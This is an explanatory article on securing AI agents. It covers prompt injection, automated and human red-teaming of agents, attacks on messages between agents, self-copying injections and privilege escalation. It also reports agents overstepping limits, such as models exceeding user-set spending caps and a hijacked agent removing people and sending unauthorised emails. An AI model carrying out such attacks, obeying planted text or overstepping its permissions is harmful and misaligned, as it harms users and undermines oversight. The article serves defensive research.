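# Making AI agents safer in deployment: multi-agent red teaming, tool sandboxing, memory isolation and plan validation

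## What is an AI agent, and how can one cause harm?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again, until the task is complete. A language model on its own only produces text, but an agent can send email, edit files, run programs and make payments. A mistake, or a sentence that a stranger has planted in a web page, can therefore lead an agent to move money, delete files or give away confidential data. Four technical methods address this risk: multi-agent red teaming, which uses agents to attack other agents and find their weaknesses; tool sandboxing, which limits what an agent's actions can affect; memory isolation, which separates and controls what agents store; and plan validation, which checks an agent's intended actions before they run.

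Agents differ in how much they are allowed to do on their own. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025), a review of 274 papers, uses a scale from Level 0, where the system only makes recommendations, to Level 3, where it plans and acts from start to finish with little or no human intervention. At Level 2, a person still approves the critical steps. The scale measures authority rather than capability, so the same model can run both a cautious assistant and a fully autonomous one.

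### The agent loop

Suppose an AI office assistant has access to a company's mailbox, supplier records and bank account. An employee asks it to pay this week's invoices, which have arrived by email. One of the emails, written by an outsider, contains text meant to redirect a payment to the outsider's account.

The agent's software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes anything. The context holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the employee's request. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments, such as a mailbox search for messages from the past seven days that contain the word "invoice". The model has no direct access to the mailbox, so a separate program runs the search and adds the list of messages to the context. The model then writes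 its next call, perhaps to open the first message, and the cycle repeats. Once the context contains amounts and account numbers, the model calls the payment tool. When nothing remains to pay, it writes a short report to the employee and the loop ends. The record of reasoning, tool calls and results is the agent's trajectory.

The outsider's text enters the context when the software returns the opened email. It is then part of the same text as the employee's request and can influence every later call.

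Shahriar and colleagues divide this cycle more finely, into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Simple agents skip planning and reflection, while others repeat action selection, execution and observation many times within a single plan. Most of the attacks in their survey target the reasoning and action-selection stages, where the agent chooses its next step, and most work without access to the model's internals.

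A plan is an ordered list of steps that the model writes before it acts, such as finding the invoices, matching each one to a supplier record, paying them and reporting the result. In a planner-executor design, one model writes the plan and others carry out the steps, while a monolithic agent plans and acts within one line of reasoning. If the model fixes the plan before it opens any email, an outsider's email cannot change the list of steps, although the details used in those steps may still come from the mailbox.

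Many agents also have persistent memory, which lets them store information and retrieve it in later sessions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that a plain model takes one input and gives one output, so a filter on each side covers it. Those filters are not enough for an agent with memory, because it can store text from a hostile document that changes what it does weeks later in an unrelated session. For example, if the office assistant records the outsider's account number as the supplier's new one, it will also send next month's payment to the outsider, even though that month's emails will show nothing suspicious.

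The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has become a common way to connect tools to a model. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced it in 2024 to link AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The application that the user runs, called the host, contains one or more clients, which connect it to servers, the programs that offer the tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026, *Architecture*). A request to use a tool contains the method (here, a tool call), the tool's name and its arguments. The release announcement for the protocol's July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) put downloads of the main developer kits at close to half a billion a month.

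That version puts the names of the method and the tool in the header of each web request, so a gateway between agent and tool can authorise or refuse a call without reading its contents. It also lets a server interrupt a call to ask the user for confirmation. Neither feature protects against a hostile server, because tool descriptions also enter the agent's context. Chu describes how a malicious server can hide instructions in them that make the agent send out sensitive data.

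### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. The attacker needs no access to the agent itself. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example. A recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve it.

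Prompt injection has been compared to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and passes the user's text separately, so the database engine never interprets that text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes commands from other text. David C therefore prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged party can trick into misusing its powers. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way engineers fixed SQL injection, and he advises designers to limit what a confused model can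 do.

In most systems, markers in the context show which passages come from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning, and developers train the model to give these sources different authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activations to find out why. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the activations. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on the activations. The researchers then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, which included passages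 in the style of the model's private reasoning. The classifier identified these passages as the model's own reasoning because of their style, and the labels made almost no difference. It gave them an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text.

The conversation was a case study on one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the team found the same pattern in other models. Role confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded in 2% of those with the least role confusion and 70% of those with the most. This suggests that the office assistant can treat a sentence in an email as the employee's instruction because it sounds like the employee, even though the software has correctly labelled it as mailbox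 content.

Researchers disagree about how much protection better training can provide. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in present architectures, because they convert instructions and data into vectors in the same space with no enforced separation. Even if the proof holds, low failure rates remain possible. When Ye and colleagues tested agents on summarising a web page, standard injections succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on all but one of the models, and 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. An attack built around their own theory then succeeded 56 to 70% of the time on the same task, so a model that resists familiar attacks may still be vulnerable to a new one.

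*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that even if someone found a clean way to separate instructions from data, a gap would remain, because false data can corrupt a tool call even when the agent obeys no outside instruction. In the invoice case, the outsider could send a forged invoice with the wrong account number and no instructions in it. An assistant that takes orders only from the employee would still read the number, as the task requires, and pay that account.

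### Four sources of harm

Researchers have studied text planted by outsiders more than any other source of harm, and it has already caused financial losses. In May 2026 an attacker posted a message on X that led two linked agents, xAI's chatbot Grok and the wallet agent Bankrbot, to transfer 3 billion tokens of a cryptocurrency out of a wallet tied to Grok's account. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, puts the loss at between $150,000 and $200,000. The entry's text is AI-generated, but the wallet's operator acknowledged the theft. The operator had recovered about 80% of the funds, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

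A case at Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, shows how much an agent's permissions matter. According to Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, Cline had set an agent to sort the bug reports on its public code repository. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands on its machine, so a planted report could have exposed the credentials for publishing Cline's software. A security researcher reported the weakness on 1 January. Cline acted only when he made it public on 9 February, and its staff then deleted the wrong credential. Eight days later a third party used the one that was still valid to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed up for about eight hours. The added code was harmless and installed an unrelated, legitimate program. Rizwan explains how a planted report could have exposed the credential but does not document that the third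 party obtained it that way.

A malicious user doesn't need to plant text for the agent to read, because he can instruct it directly. For example, an employee could tell the office assistant to pay a supplier he has invented. Criminals can also run their own agents. The security firm Straiker alleged that attackers had used agents built on several commercial models against more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* cautions that the figure counts organisations targeted, not necessarily breached, and that nobody has independently verified the findings for all of them.

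The assistant can also cause harm by mistake, for example by misreading a decimal point or paying the same invoice twice because a reminder looked like a new bill. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic AI Security* that a badly worded request can accidentally override the developer's instructions, and that an agent's behaviour can drift over a long conversation even without an attacker. The user may well bear the cost. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, warns in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks regard a purchase by an authorised agent as the customer's responsibility.

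A model can also take steps that nobody authorised in order to finish its task. For example, if the company's payment limit blocks the last invoice, an assistant might raise the limit. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine exceeded spending caps that the user had set. A filter that looks for hostile instructions would not help here, because the model itself chooses the unauthorised step.

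### Where the four methods act

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before others do. It takes place outside the loop, ideally before the assistant handles real money. Attacking models write many versions of the hostile email, run the assistant on each, and record whether the payment goes to the wrong account. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked test cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The choice of unit matters, because one success in ten tries at a single invoice is 10% of attempts but 100% of cases. A demanding test uses adaptive attacks, which the tester designs or tunes against the particular defence.

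A sandbox is an environment that limits the files, networks, processes and credentials a program can reach while it runs. It applies least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the permissions its current task needs. Cline adopted this principle after its incident and will limit any future automation of the kind to reading, with no ability to run commands. Consumers grant access more freely, and TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

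David C relays a simple rule that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whichever party's text it is processing. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the outsider's email from triggering a payment, but it would also stop the assistant from paying any invoice it had just read, since every invoice comes from an outsider. An assistant that refuses every payment has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so researchers also report a defence's effect on utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the defence on.

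Memory isolation applies when the agent writes to its memory store and when it reads from it. It can keep the outsider's account number out of the supplier notes, or record where the number came from (its provenance) so that the agent does not mistake it in a later session for one the employee confirmed.

Plan validation checks an action after the model proposes it and before the software executes it. The software holds the payment call and tests it against a policy, a machine-checkable statement of which actions are allowed and under what conditions. A suitable policy here would permit payments only to accounts already in the supplier records. This would catch the redirected payment whether the email contained an instruction or just a false account number, and it would also catch some of the assistant's own mistakes. But the check depends on the records being correct. If the assistant can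 also edit them, an email that first gets it to change the supplier's details will make the payment pass the check.

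## How do teams of attacking models search for an agent's weaknesses?

Early automated red teaming often relied on a single attacking model. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) cites PAIR, in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until a chatbot answers a request it should have refused. Researchers call such a prompt a jailbreak. A single attacker has to choose an approach, write the prompt, judge whether the reply counts as a success and, if not, work out what went wrong. Later systems divide these jobs among several models, or among several copies of one model with different instructions.

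AutoRedTeamer (2025) uses two agents. According to *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (2026), one searches the research literature for new attacks and implements them, while the other writes test cases and uses a memory of earlier results to choose which attacks to combine. X-Teaming (2025) has separate agents for planning an attack, carrying it out and checking the outcome.

One reason for the split is that explaining why an attack failed and writing the next one take different skills. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) compared three arrangements: an outside model did both jobs, the target agent did both, or the target explained the failure and an outside model wrote the next attack. The third worked best. The target's criticism helped most with indirect prompt injection, where a failure can depend on what the agent read and what its tools returned. The target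 has all of that in its context, while an outside critic may not.

### One round against the invoice assistant

Suppose the company that owns the invoice assistant wants to test it before connecting it to the real bank account. Its engineers build a copy with a test mailbox, invented supplier records and a payment tool that logs transfers without making them.

A strategist model picks a harm to aim for (a payment to an account the company has never used), a place to attack from (an email from an outsider) and a style of persuasion (such as a false claim of authority). A writer model composes the email and fills the rest of the mailbox with ordinary invoices. The test software then gives the assistant the employee's usual request and saves the trajectory.

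A judge model reads the trajectory and the payment log. Suppose the assistant opened the hostile email, looked up the supplier, found that the account numbers differed and left that invoice unpaid. The judge records that the attack failed. A critic model identifies the comparison with the supplier records as the step that stopped the attack, and passes this to a reviser. The reviser then targets the records instead of trying to hurry the payment. If the assistant changes the supplier's account number in the next run and then pays the invoice, the engineers have learned that it can edit the data its own check depends on.

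Zhu and Yang's system, TrajRed, scores each attack by how close it came to succeeding, instead of recording only success or failure. The score measures how far the agent got through the sequence of tool calls that the attacker's goal would require, and TrajRed uses it to train the model that writes the attacks. Zhu and Yang tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel and office work. On the workplace-messaging tasks, TrajRed's attack success rate was 77.1%, against 58.3% for the best automatic method they compared it with.

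### Generating varied tests

A team that keeps improving one attack may find only one weakness. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) therefore first writes plain test cases that cover many kinds of harm, then makes each one harder for the agent to refuse. It needs only the agent's outputs and trajectories, not access to its internals.

In the first stage, a generator model receives a list of the agent's tools and a broad category of risk, such as leaking sensitive information. It names six specific outcomes, such as leaking a password, and writes five test cases for each. Before writing a case, it reads the earlier ones for the same outcome, and the new case must differ from them in either the sequence of tool calls or the hostile content the agent meets. Zhou and colleagues ran this for 16 simulated agents with four risk categories each, producing 1,920 cases.

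SIRAJ's cases covered an average of 28.4 distinct tool sequences per agent and category, compared with 15.6 when the model wrote 30 cases independently. Zhou and colleagues put the overall gain in coverage at 2 to 2.5 times, with the lower figure for tool sequences and the higher one for outcomes. Part of this gain comes from asking the generator for more. The independently written cases covered 6.68 outcomes on average, slightly more than the six in SIRAJ's main run, so SIRAJ covers more outcomes only when the generator has to list more of them (the researchers went up to 15). Part of SIRAJ's advantage over Agent-SafetyBench, a fixed set of 429 cases, also comes from having more cases. When the researchers cut SIRAJ down to the same number, it covered 6.6 tool sequences per agent and category, compared with the benchmark's 5.8.

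The second stage takes the cases that the agent refused and revises them for up to three rounds. The attacker chooses from a library of strategies, such as urgency or technical jargon, and is told not to change the harm itself, since it could otherwise drift towards an easier target. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and an agent built on GPT-5-mini, three independent attempts succeeded on 34.2% of the refused cases. The figure rose to 37.8% when the attacker could read its earlier attempts, and to 45.6% when it could also read what the agent had done in response.

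DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which makes large campaigns slow and expensive. The team therefore used distillation, training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B to imitate R1's successful attacks. R1's normal reasoning was long and repetitive, so they first had it reason under four headings: what the test is for, why earlier attempts failed, which strategies to use and how to apply them. After distillation, they trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that work.

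The small model's average success rate on refused cases across five target set-ups rose from 25.4% to 51.2%, compared with 45.2% for R1. It also wrote only about a third as much text as R1. But most of its lead came from the four headings, because R1 reached 50.7% when it used them too. The small model did worse than R1 on agents whose tools were all absent from the training data, which would often be the case for a company testing its own in-house software.

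### Searching an archive of attacks

SIRAJ revises each test case separately, so a trick that succeeds in one case doesn't carry over to the next. *T-MAP* (2026), from researchers at KAIST, UCLA and the company DeepAuto.ai, describes a system that passes such tricks on. It uses MAP-Elites, a form of evolutionary search that keeps the best example of each kind instead of a single overall best. The system sorts prompts into a grid of 64 cells, one for each combination of eight categories of harm and eight styles of attack. The prompts go straight to the agent, as a malicious user's would. In the invoice case, one cell would hold the best prompt found so far for a dishonest employee to cause a financial loss by claiming false authority.

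At each step of the search, the software picks a parent cell from those that have already made some progress and a target cell at random from the whole grid. An analyst model reads both trajectories and notes what worked in the parent and what failed in the target. A second model uses these notes to write a new prompt for the target cell. It also uses a graph of tool calls, which records how often one call has successfully followed another and why any failures occurred. The graph steers it towards sequences that the agent can complete.

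The agent then runs the prompt, and a judge model grades the result on four levels: refusal, error, partial completion or full completion. A new prompt replaces the old one in its cell if it reaches a higher level. If the levels are equal, the judge compares the two trajectories and keeps the prompt whose trajectory came closer to serious harm.

The researchers ran 300 prompts in each of five environments, where an agent built on GPT-5-mini could run code, send Slack messages, use Gmail, browse the web or manage files. By the end, an average of 57.8% of T-MAP's cells held an attack that the agent had fully carried out. Ordinary evolution, which alters successful prompts without analysing trajectories, reached 32.5%, and refining each cell on its own reached 15.6%. In a separate test, removing the tool graph lowered T-MAP's average from 58.4% to 45.7% and nearly doubled the share of attacks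 that ended in tool errors.

The rates varied widely between environments, from 84.4% for files to 37.5% for the browser. The browser result was also unstable, averaging 25.0% over three repeat runs. In most of the single environments, a campaign cost less than $5 in model fees, which is cheap enough to repeat after every software update. Deployed agents usually have permission checks and user confirmations that these test agents lacked, and the paper acknowledges that its rates may not apply to them.

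### Evolving the attacking system itself

People designed the division of labour in SIRAJ and T-MAP, whereas in *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) a model does the designing. This "meta agent", GPT-5, starts with two attacking systems designed by people and their success rates, then writes the code for several new ones. The software tests each new system on a small set of harmful requests and the best one on a larger set. It then adds the best system to the archive that the meta agent reads before writing the next generation. The attacking systems also share a record of failed prompts so that later systems don't repeat them.

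On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the evolved systems found a working jailbreak for 96% of requests to Llama-2-7B, 98% for Llama-3-8B and 100% for Qwen3-8B. Adversarial Reasoning, an earlier method designed by people, scored 60%, 88% and 80%. The targets were chatbots without tools, and an attack succeeded if the chatbot wrote a harmful answer. The experiments therefore show that a model can design an effective attacking team, but they didn't test whether such a team can make an agent misuse its tools.

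Those three are small open models, but the evolved systems also worked on larger commercial ones without adjustment. They reached 100% on GPT-5.1 and 88% on GPT-5.2, compared with 95.5% and 75.5% for X-Teaming. The two were level at about 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5, and X-Teaming did better on Claude Sonnet 3.5, with 67.9% against 60%.

The search still depended heavily on human work. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two starting systems, the search stopped improving after the second generation. It also did worse with DeepSeek-R1 as the meta agent.

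### Public competitions

Companies also pay people to attack agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Contestants attacked agents built on 22 models without knowing which model each agent used. They could write to the agent directly or plant instructions in the data it read.

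Its successor focused on planted instructions and also required that the agent's final reply not reveal the attack. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants, with 8,648 successes across 13 models and 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

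Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, which a real attacker would usually have to find out. But they had to succeed in a single message. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts until the end of the contest, with no sign that people were running out of attacks that worked.

These rates look tiny beside those of the automated systems, but they measure something else.

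| Source | What the success rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Initially refused test cases that succeed within three rounds | 51.2% for the 8B attacker |
| *T-MAP* | Archive cells whose best prompt led to the full harm | 57.8% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Harmful requests for which the system found a jailbreak | 96 to 100% on three small models |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Single attempts by contestants | 0.5 to 8.5%, depending on the model |

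The competition's results look quite different when counted by combination of model and scenario. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark from 2,679 of the successful attacks, taking at most nine from each combination. At least 298 of the 533 possible combinations, more than half, must therefore have had a successful attack.

A fair comparison of human and automated attackers would give both the same targets, goals and budgets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) comes closer to this than most studies, but its human contestants had to get the agent to complete both the user's legitimate task and the attacker's, while the automated attacks had to achieve only the attacker's.

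For now, an automated team has the practical advantage that it can run overnight on every new version of an agent. People bring ideas from outside an automated system's list of strategies, although a few skilled contestants accounted for much of the result in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), further rounds of that competition took place in April, June, July and August 2026, and a three-week bug bounty now extends it to agents in commercial use.

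### Repairing what the attackers find

A successful attack is useful to an agent's owner only if it leads to a repair. The most detailed account from a developer is OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which covers the agent in its web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that learned from its successes and failures. While still reasoning about an attack, this model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft several times before finalizing it. Access to the agent's private reasoning gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who never see it.

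In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI also reports that its attacker found strategies that did not appear in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that currently work, which is called adversarial training. By December 2025 it had released one such version to all Atlas users. Other findings led to changes outside the model, in monitoring, in the safety instructions placed in its context and in the surrounding software. The company also copies attacks it sees in the real world and feeds them into the same process. It published no success rates from before and after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much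 the agent improved. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

How a company fixes a weakness matters as much as finding it. If red teaming shows that the invoice assistant will edit a supplier's account number because of an email, the company could train the assistant to ignore such emails. But the training might not cover the next variation, just as most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested resisted familiar injections but not a new kind. Removing the assistant's permission to edit supplier records would block this route however the email is worded.

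Zhu and Yang turn red-team results into a guard, TrajGuard, that runs alongside the agent. It stores the dangerous trajectories that TrajRed discovered and steps in when a live task begins to resemble one. TrajGuard brought attack success close to zero for every attack method they tried, and to 0.0% for TrajRed, while the agent kept completing its legitimate tasks. The TrajRed result is the least surprising, since the stored trajectories came from TrajRed's own attacks. An attacker who knew about the guard could look for a trajectory unlike any it had stored.

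### Wrong verdicts, repeated findings and clean results

Software can judge some results without a model. For example, a payment log shows whether money went to the wrong account, and Dziemian and colleagues used checks of this kind in 39 of their 41 scenarios. It is harder to define in code whether a reply hides an attack or a post spreads misinformation, so most systems use a judge model for these questions.

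Judge models make mistakes in both directions. T-MAP's judge was too strict, and graded 29.8% of the attacks that human annotators considered complete as only partial. The judge in Yuan and colleagues' study was too lenient. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88.5% of 200 sampled replies, but of the replies that the annotators had rejected, it accepted a quarter as jailbreaks.

Such errors do more damage when the attacker learns from the judge's verdicts, because the search then favours whatever the judge wrongly accepts. To check for this, Yuan and colleagues scored their attacks again with a different judge, and the evolved systems still did much better than earlier methods. Zhou and colleagues used the same judge model to train their small attacker and to score it, but the judge agreed with human labels on 94 of 100 trajectories from the test set.

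*CART* (2026) measures the judge's influence directly. It tested each of seven models as attacker and as judge, in all 49 combinations, against the same target. Every judge then scored one fixed set of prompts and replies. Any disagreement on this set comes from the judges alone, because no attacker has adapted to them.

Many successful attacks can also exploit a single flaw. If a hundred differently worded emails all rely on the assistant's ability to edit supplier records, one repair is enough. Systems that search for successful attacks tend to return to what worked before. In one run by Yuan and colleagues, all ten generations used attack templates, and eight used the same method of suppressing refusals. They suspect that the meta agent was falling back on published research in its training data. Rewarding attacks for being unlike earlier successes made the results more varied. T-MAP instead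 counts the distinct tool sequences behind successful attacks, and found an average of 21.8 per environment, against 12.8 for ordinary evolution. This is a better measure than the number of prompts, although different sequences can still exploit the same flaw.

A red-teaming campaign that finds no successful attack is weak evidence that an agent is safe. In the competition on planted instructions, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. If every attempt had that chance independently, a campaign of 300 attempts, T-MAP's budget for one environment, would find no successful attack about 22% of the time. An attacker who can send thousands of emails would probably find one.

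The calculation also assumes that the campaign's attacks are as good as the real attacker's. When T-MAP replaced its attacking model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with Gemma-4-31B, the success rate against the same code-running agent fell from 56.2% to 18.8%, though the agent was no safer. Some of the replacement models it tried wrote poorer attacks, and others refused more often to write them. A low success rate can also be misleading when the agent is weak. Zhu and Yang point out that an agent may fail to carry out an attack simply because it isn't capable enough to finish the steps. Its score could then get worse when the owner upgrades the model. A campaign also can't reveal weaknesses in parts of the system it doesn't test. SIRAJ, for example, tests one agent at a time and leaves out the messages that agents send to each other.

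## What new failures appear when agents work together?

Developers often split a task among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. The company with the invoice assistant might replace it with three agents: a reader that opens the mailbox, a checker that compares invoices with the supplier records, and a payer that controls the bank account. The split has a security benefit because the payer never opens an outsider's email. But the payer acts on messages from the other two agents, and an outsider's text or a mistake in those messages can still lead to a wrong payment.

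### Why agents trust each other

The reader, checker and payer form a chain, in which each agent receives messages only from the one before it. In a hierarchy, lower agents work on parts of a task and send their results to a parent, which decides what to do with them. In an open network, any agent can message any other.

In all three arrangements, an agent is supposed to act on what other agents send it. A developer can tell an agent to treat web pages purely as information, but an agent that treated every request from another agent that way would be useless. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested whether 18 models would install and run malware. Direct injection worked on 17 of them and a poisoned document on 15, but a request from another agent worked on all 18. These figures count the models that could be compromised, not how often each one complied. Because the gaps are just one model and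 three models, they are modest evidence that requests from other agents get past defences that stop other routes.

The receiving agent also can't easily check what a message is based on. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that an approving agent may take an earlier agent's confidence score as independent confirmation. If the agent that reads email reports that it is 95% sure of an account number, the agent that makes the payment may count the score as separate evidence, although the number and the score both come from the same email.

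### Altering the messages between agents

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle, which changes only the messages sent to one agent and leaves the agents themselves intact. An outside model intercepts these messages, writes instructions for the victim and adapts those instructions as the conversation develops. Such an attacker might sit on the network between agents running on different servers.

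The team built groups of three to six agents with two common frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. The agents answered multiple-choice science questions and wrote short programs. The attacker wanted the group either to refuse the task or to make a specific change to its output, such as giving a wrong answer or adding a function that scans the user's files. The final output met the attacker's goal in more than 40% of tasks in all 64 combinations of framework, arrangement, dataset and goal, and in more than 70% of tasks in 50 of them. The highest rates, 98.5% for a specific change and 99.3% for a refusal, were both in chains.

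The arrangement made a large difference to some tasks and little to others, as these AutoGen results for specific changes show.

| Arrangement | Wrong answers to biology questions | Extra function in programs |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1% | 96.9% |
| Hierarchy | 40.7% | 90.5% |
| Everyone talks to everyone | 43.9% | 92.4% |
| Random connections | 51.5% | 76.8% |

When agents work in a chain, those after the attacked agent see only what it passes on. Agents that discuss a question have also worked on it themselves and can object to a wrong answer from the attacked agent. They object less when it adds an extra function to a program, probably because the program still does its job.

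The attack's success also depended on when the victim spoke. When all the agents could talk to each other, the attack on biology answers succeeded 43.9% of the time against the second agent to speak and 95.3% against the third and last. In the hierarchy, success rose from 19.5% with the least persuasive version of the attacker's instructions to 40.7% with the most persuasive. A confident agent can also mislead another about which tool to use. In an example from *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), an agent asked to send a text message correctly favoured a tool with "SMS" in its name until another agent insisted that the real messaging tool was the one named "petFood".

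He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems that imitate software companies. MetaGPT, a chain of agents with no step for catching errors, produced the attacker's function in 75.7% to 100% of tasks, depending on the dataset and the agent attacked. ChatDev sets a goal and an expected output for each phase. Attacks that intercepted messages to its two senior executives never succeeded, while attacks on its technology chief and programmer, who help write the code, succeeded 45% to 69% of the time.

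All these agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. In a simulated marketplace, Microsoft found that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to injections that had worked on GPT-4o. But even GPT-5 struggled in a larger network, where single malicious messages spread between agents. The two findings involve different models, so they don't show how much of the difference was due to the network.

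According to copilot-autogent's *What Red-Teaming Misses When Agents Talk to Each Other*, the experiment in Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) ran on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents interacted through forums, direct messages and a marketplace, and had reputation scores. The attacks relied on ordinary behaviour, such as forwarding messages and seeking consensus. Testing a single agent would not have shown that this behaviour was dangerous.

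### How injected instructions spread

*Prompt Infection* (2024) describes a prompt injection that copies itself from agent to agent. The first agent reads a hostile document, and its output carries the instructions to the next agent. In the invoice chain, the outsider's text would reach the payer even though only the reader had opened the email.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested self-copying instructions on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source framework for personal agents that run continuously. OpenClaw agents can edit their own standing instructions, and the framework reloads these at every start without checking who wrote them. An infection can therefore survive a restart. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, run on an isolated network with five models, and in 82% of the trials where the instructions arrived in an add-on from the framework's public marketplace.

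The instructions spread less far when agents had to repeat them in their own words. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests capped at five agents, infections passed through an average of three agents as plain text and more than four when agents shared a link or an add-on. It also reports that blocking the harmful command sometimes left the instructions in place. The agent then did no damage itself but still infected others, and it could become harmful if its owner later gave it more permissions.

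OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had the critical controls switched on. This shows that few owners use these controls, but not that an attacker could infect all of those agents.

### Borrowing another agent's permissions

An agent can become a confused deputy through an ordinary request as well as through a planted instruction. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who isn't allowed to see the company's salary database but asks for salaries from an agent that has access. If the agent checks only its own permissions, it will hand them over.

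The request can also come from another agent. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) set up a home system in which a user had installed a search agent from an outside source. The agent had hidden instructions to ask the other agents to unlock the front door whenever the user searched for something. It had no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent did and opened the door. A search agent without hidden instructions could cause the same result after reading a web page that contained malicious ones.

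The security company AppOmni found a similar weakness in a commercial product, ServiceNow's business software platform Now Assist. Under the default settings, its agents could recruit each other even with protection features switched on. A low-privileged agent could get a higher-privileged one to send out sensitive data, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*. AppOmni's Aaron Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this was "expected behavior" under those settings and not a bug in the AI. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such behaviour, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

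### Two weeks with six live agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and lasting memory, and connected them to chat servers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave and found at least ten significant security breaches. They aimed to show that particular failures can happen and did not measure how often they do.

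In one case, a researcher persuaded Ash, someone else's agent, to help write rules for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the rules in its memory, but the researcher could still edit them. After he added new ones, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and sent emails without permission. It also shared the rules with another agent without being asked.

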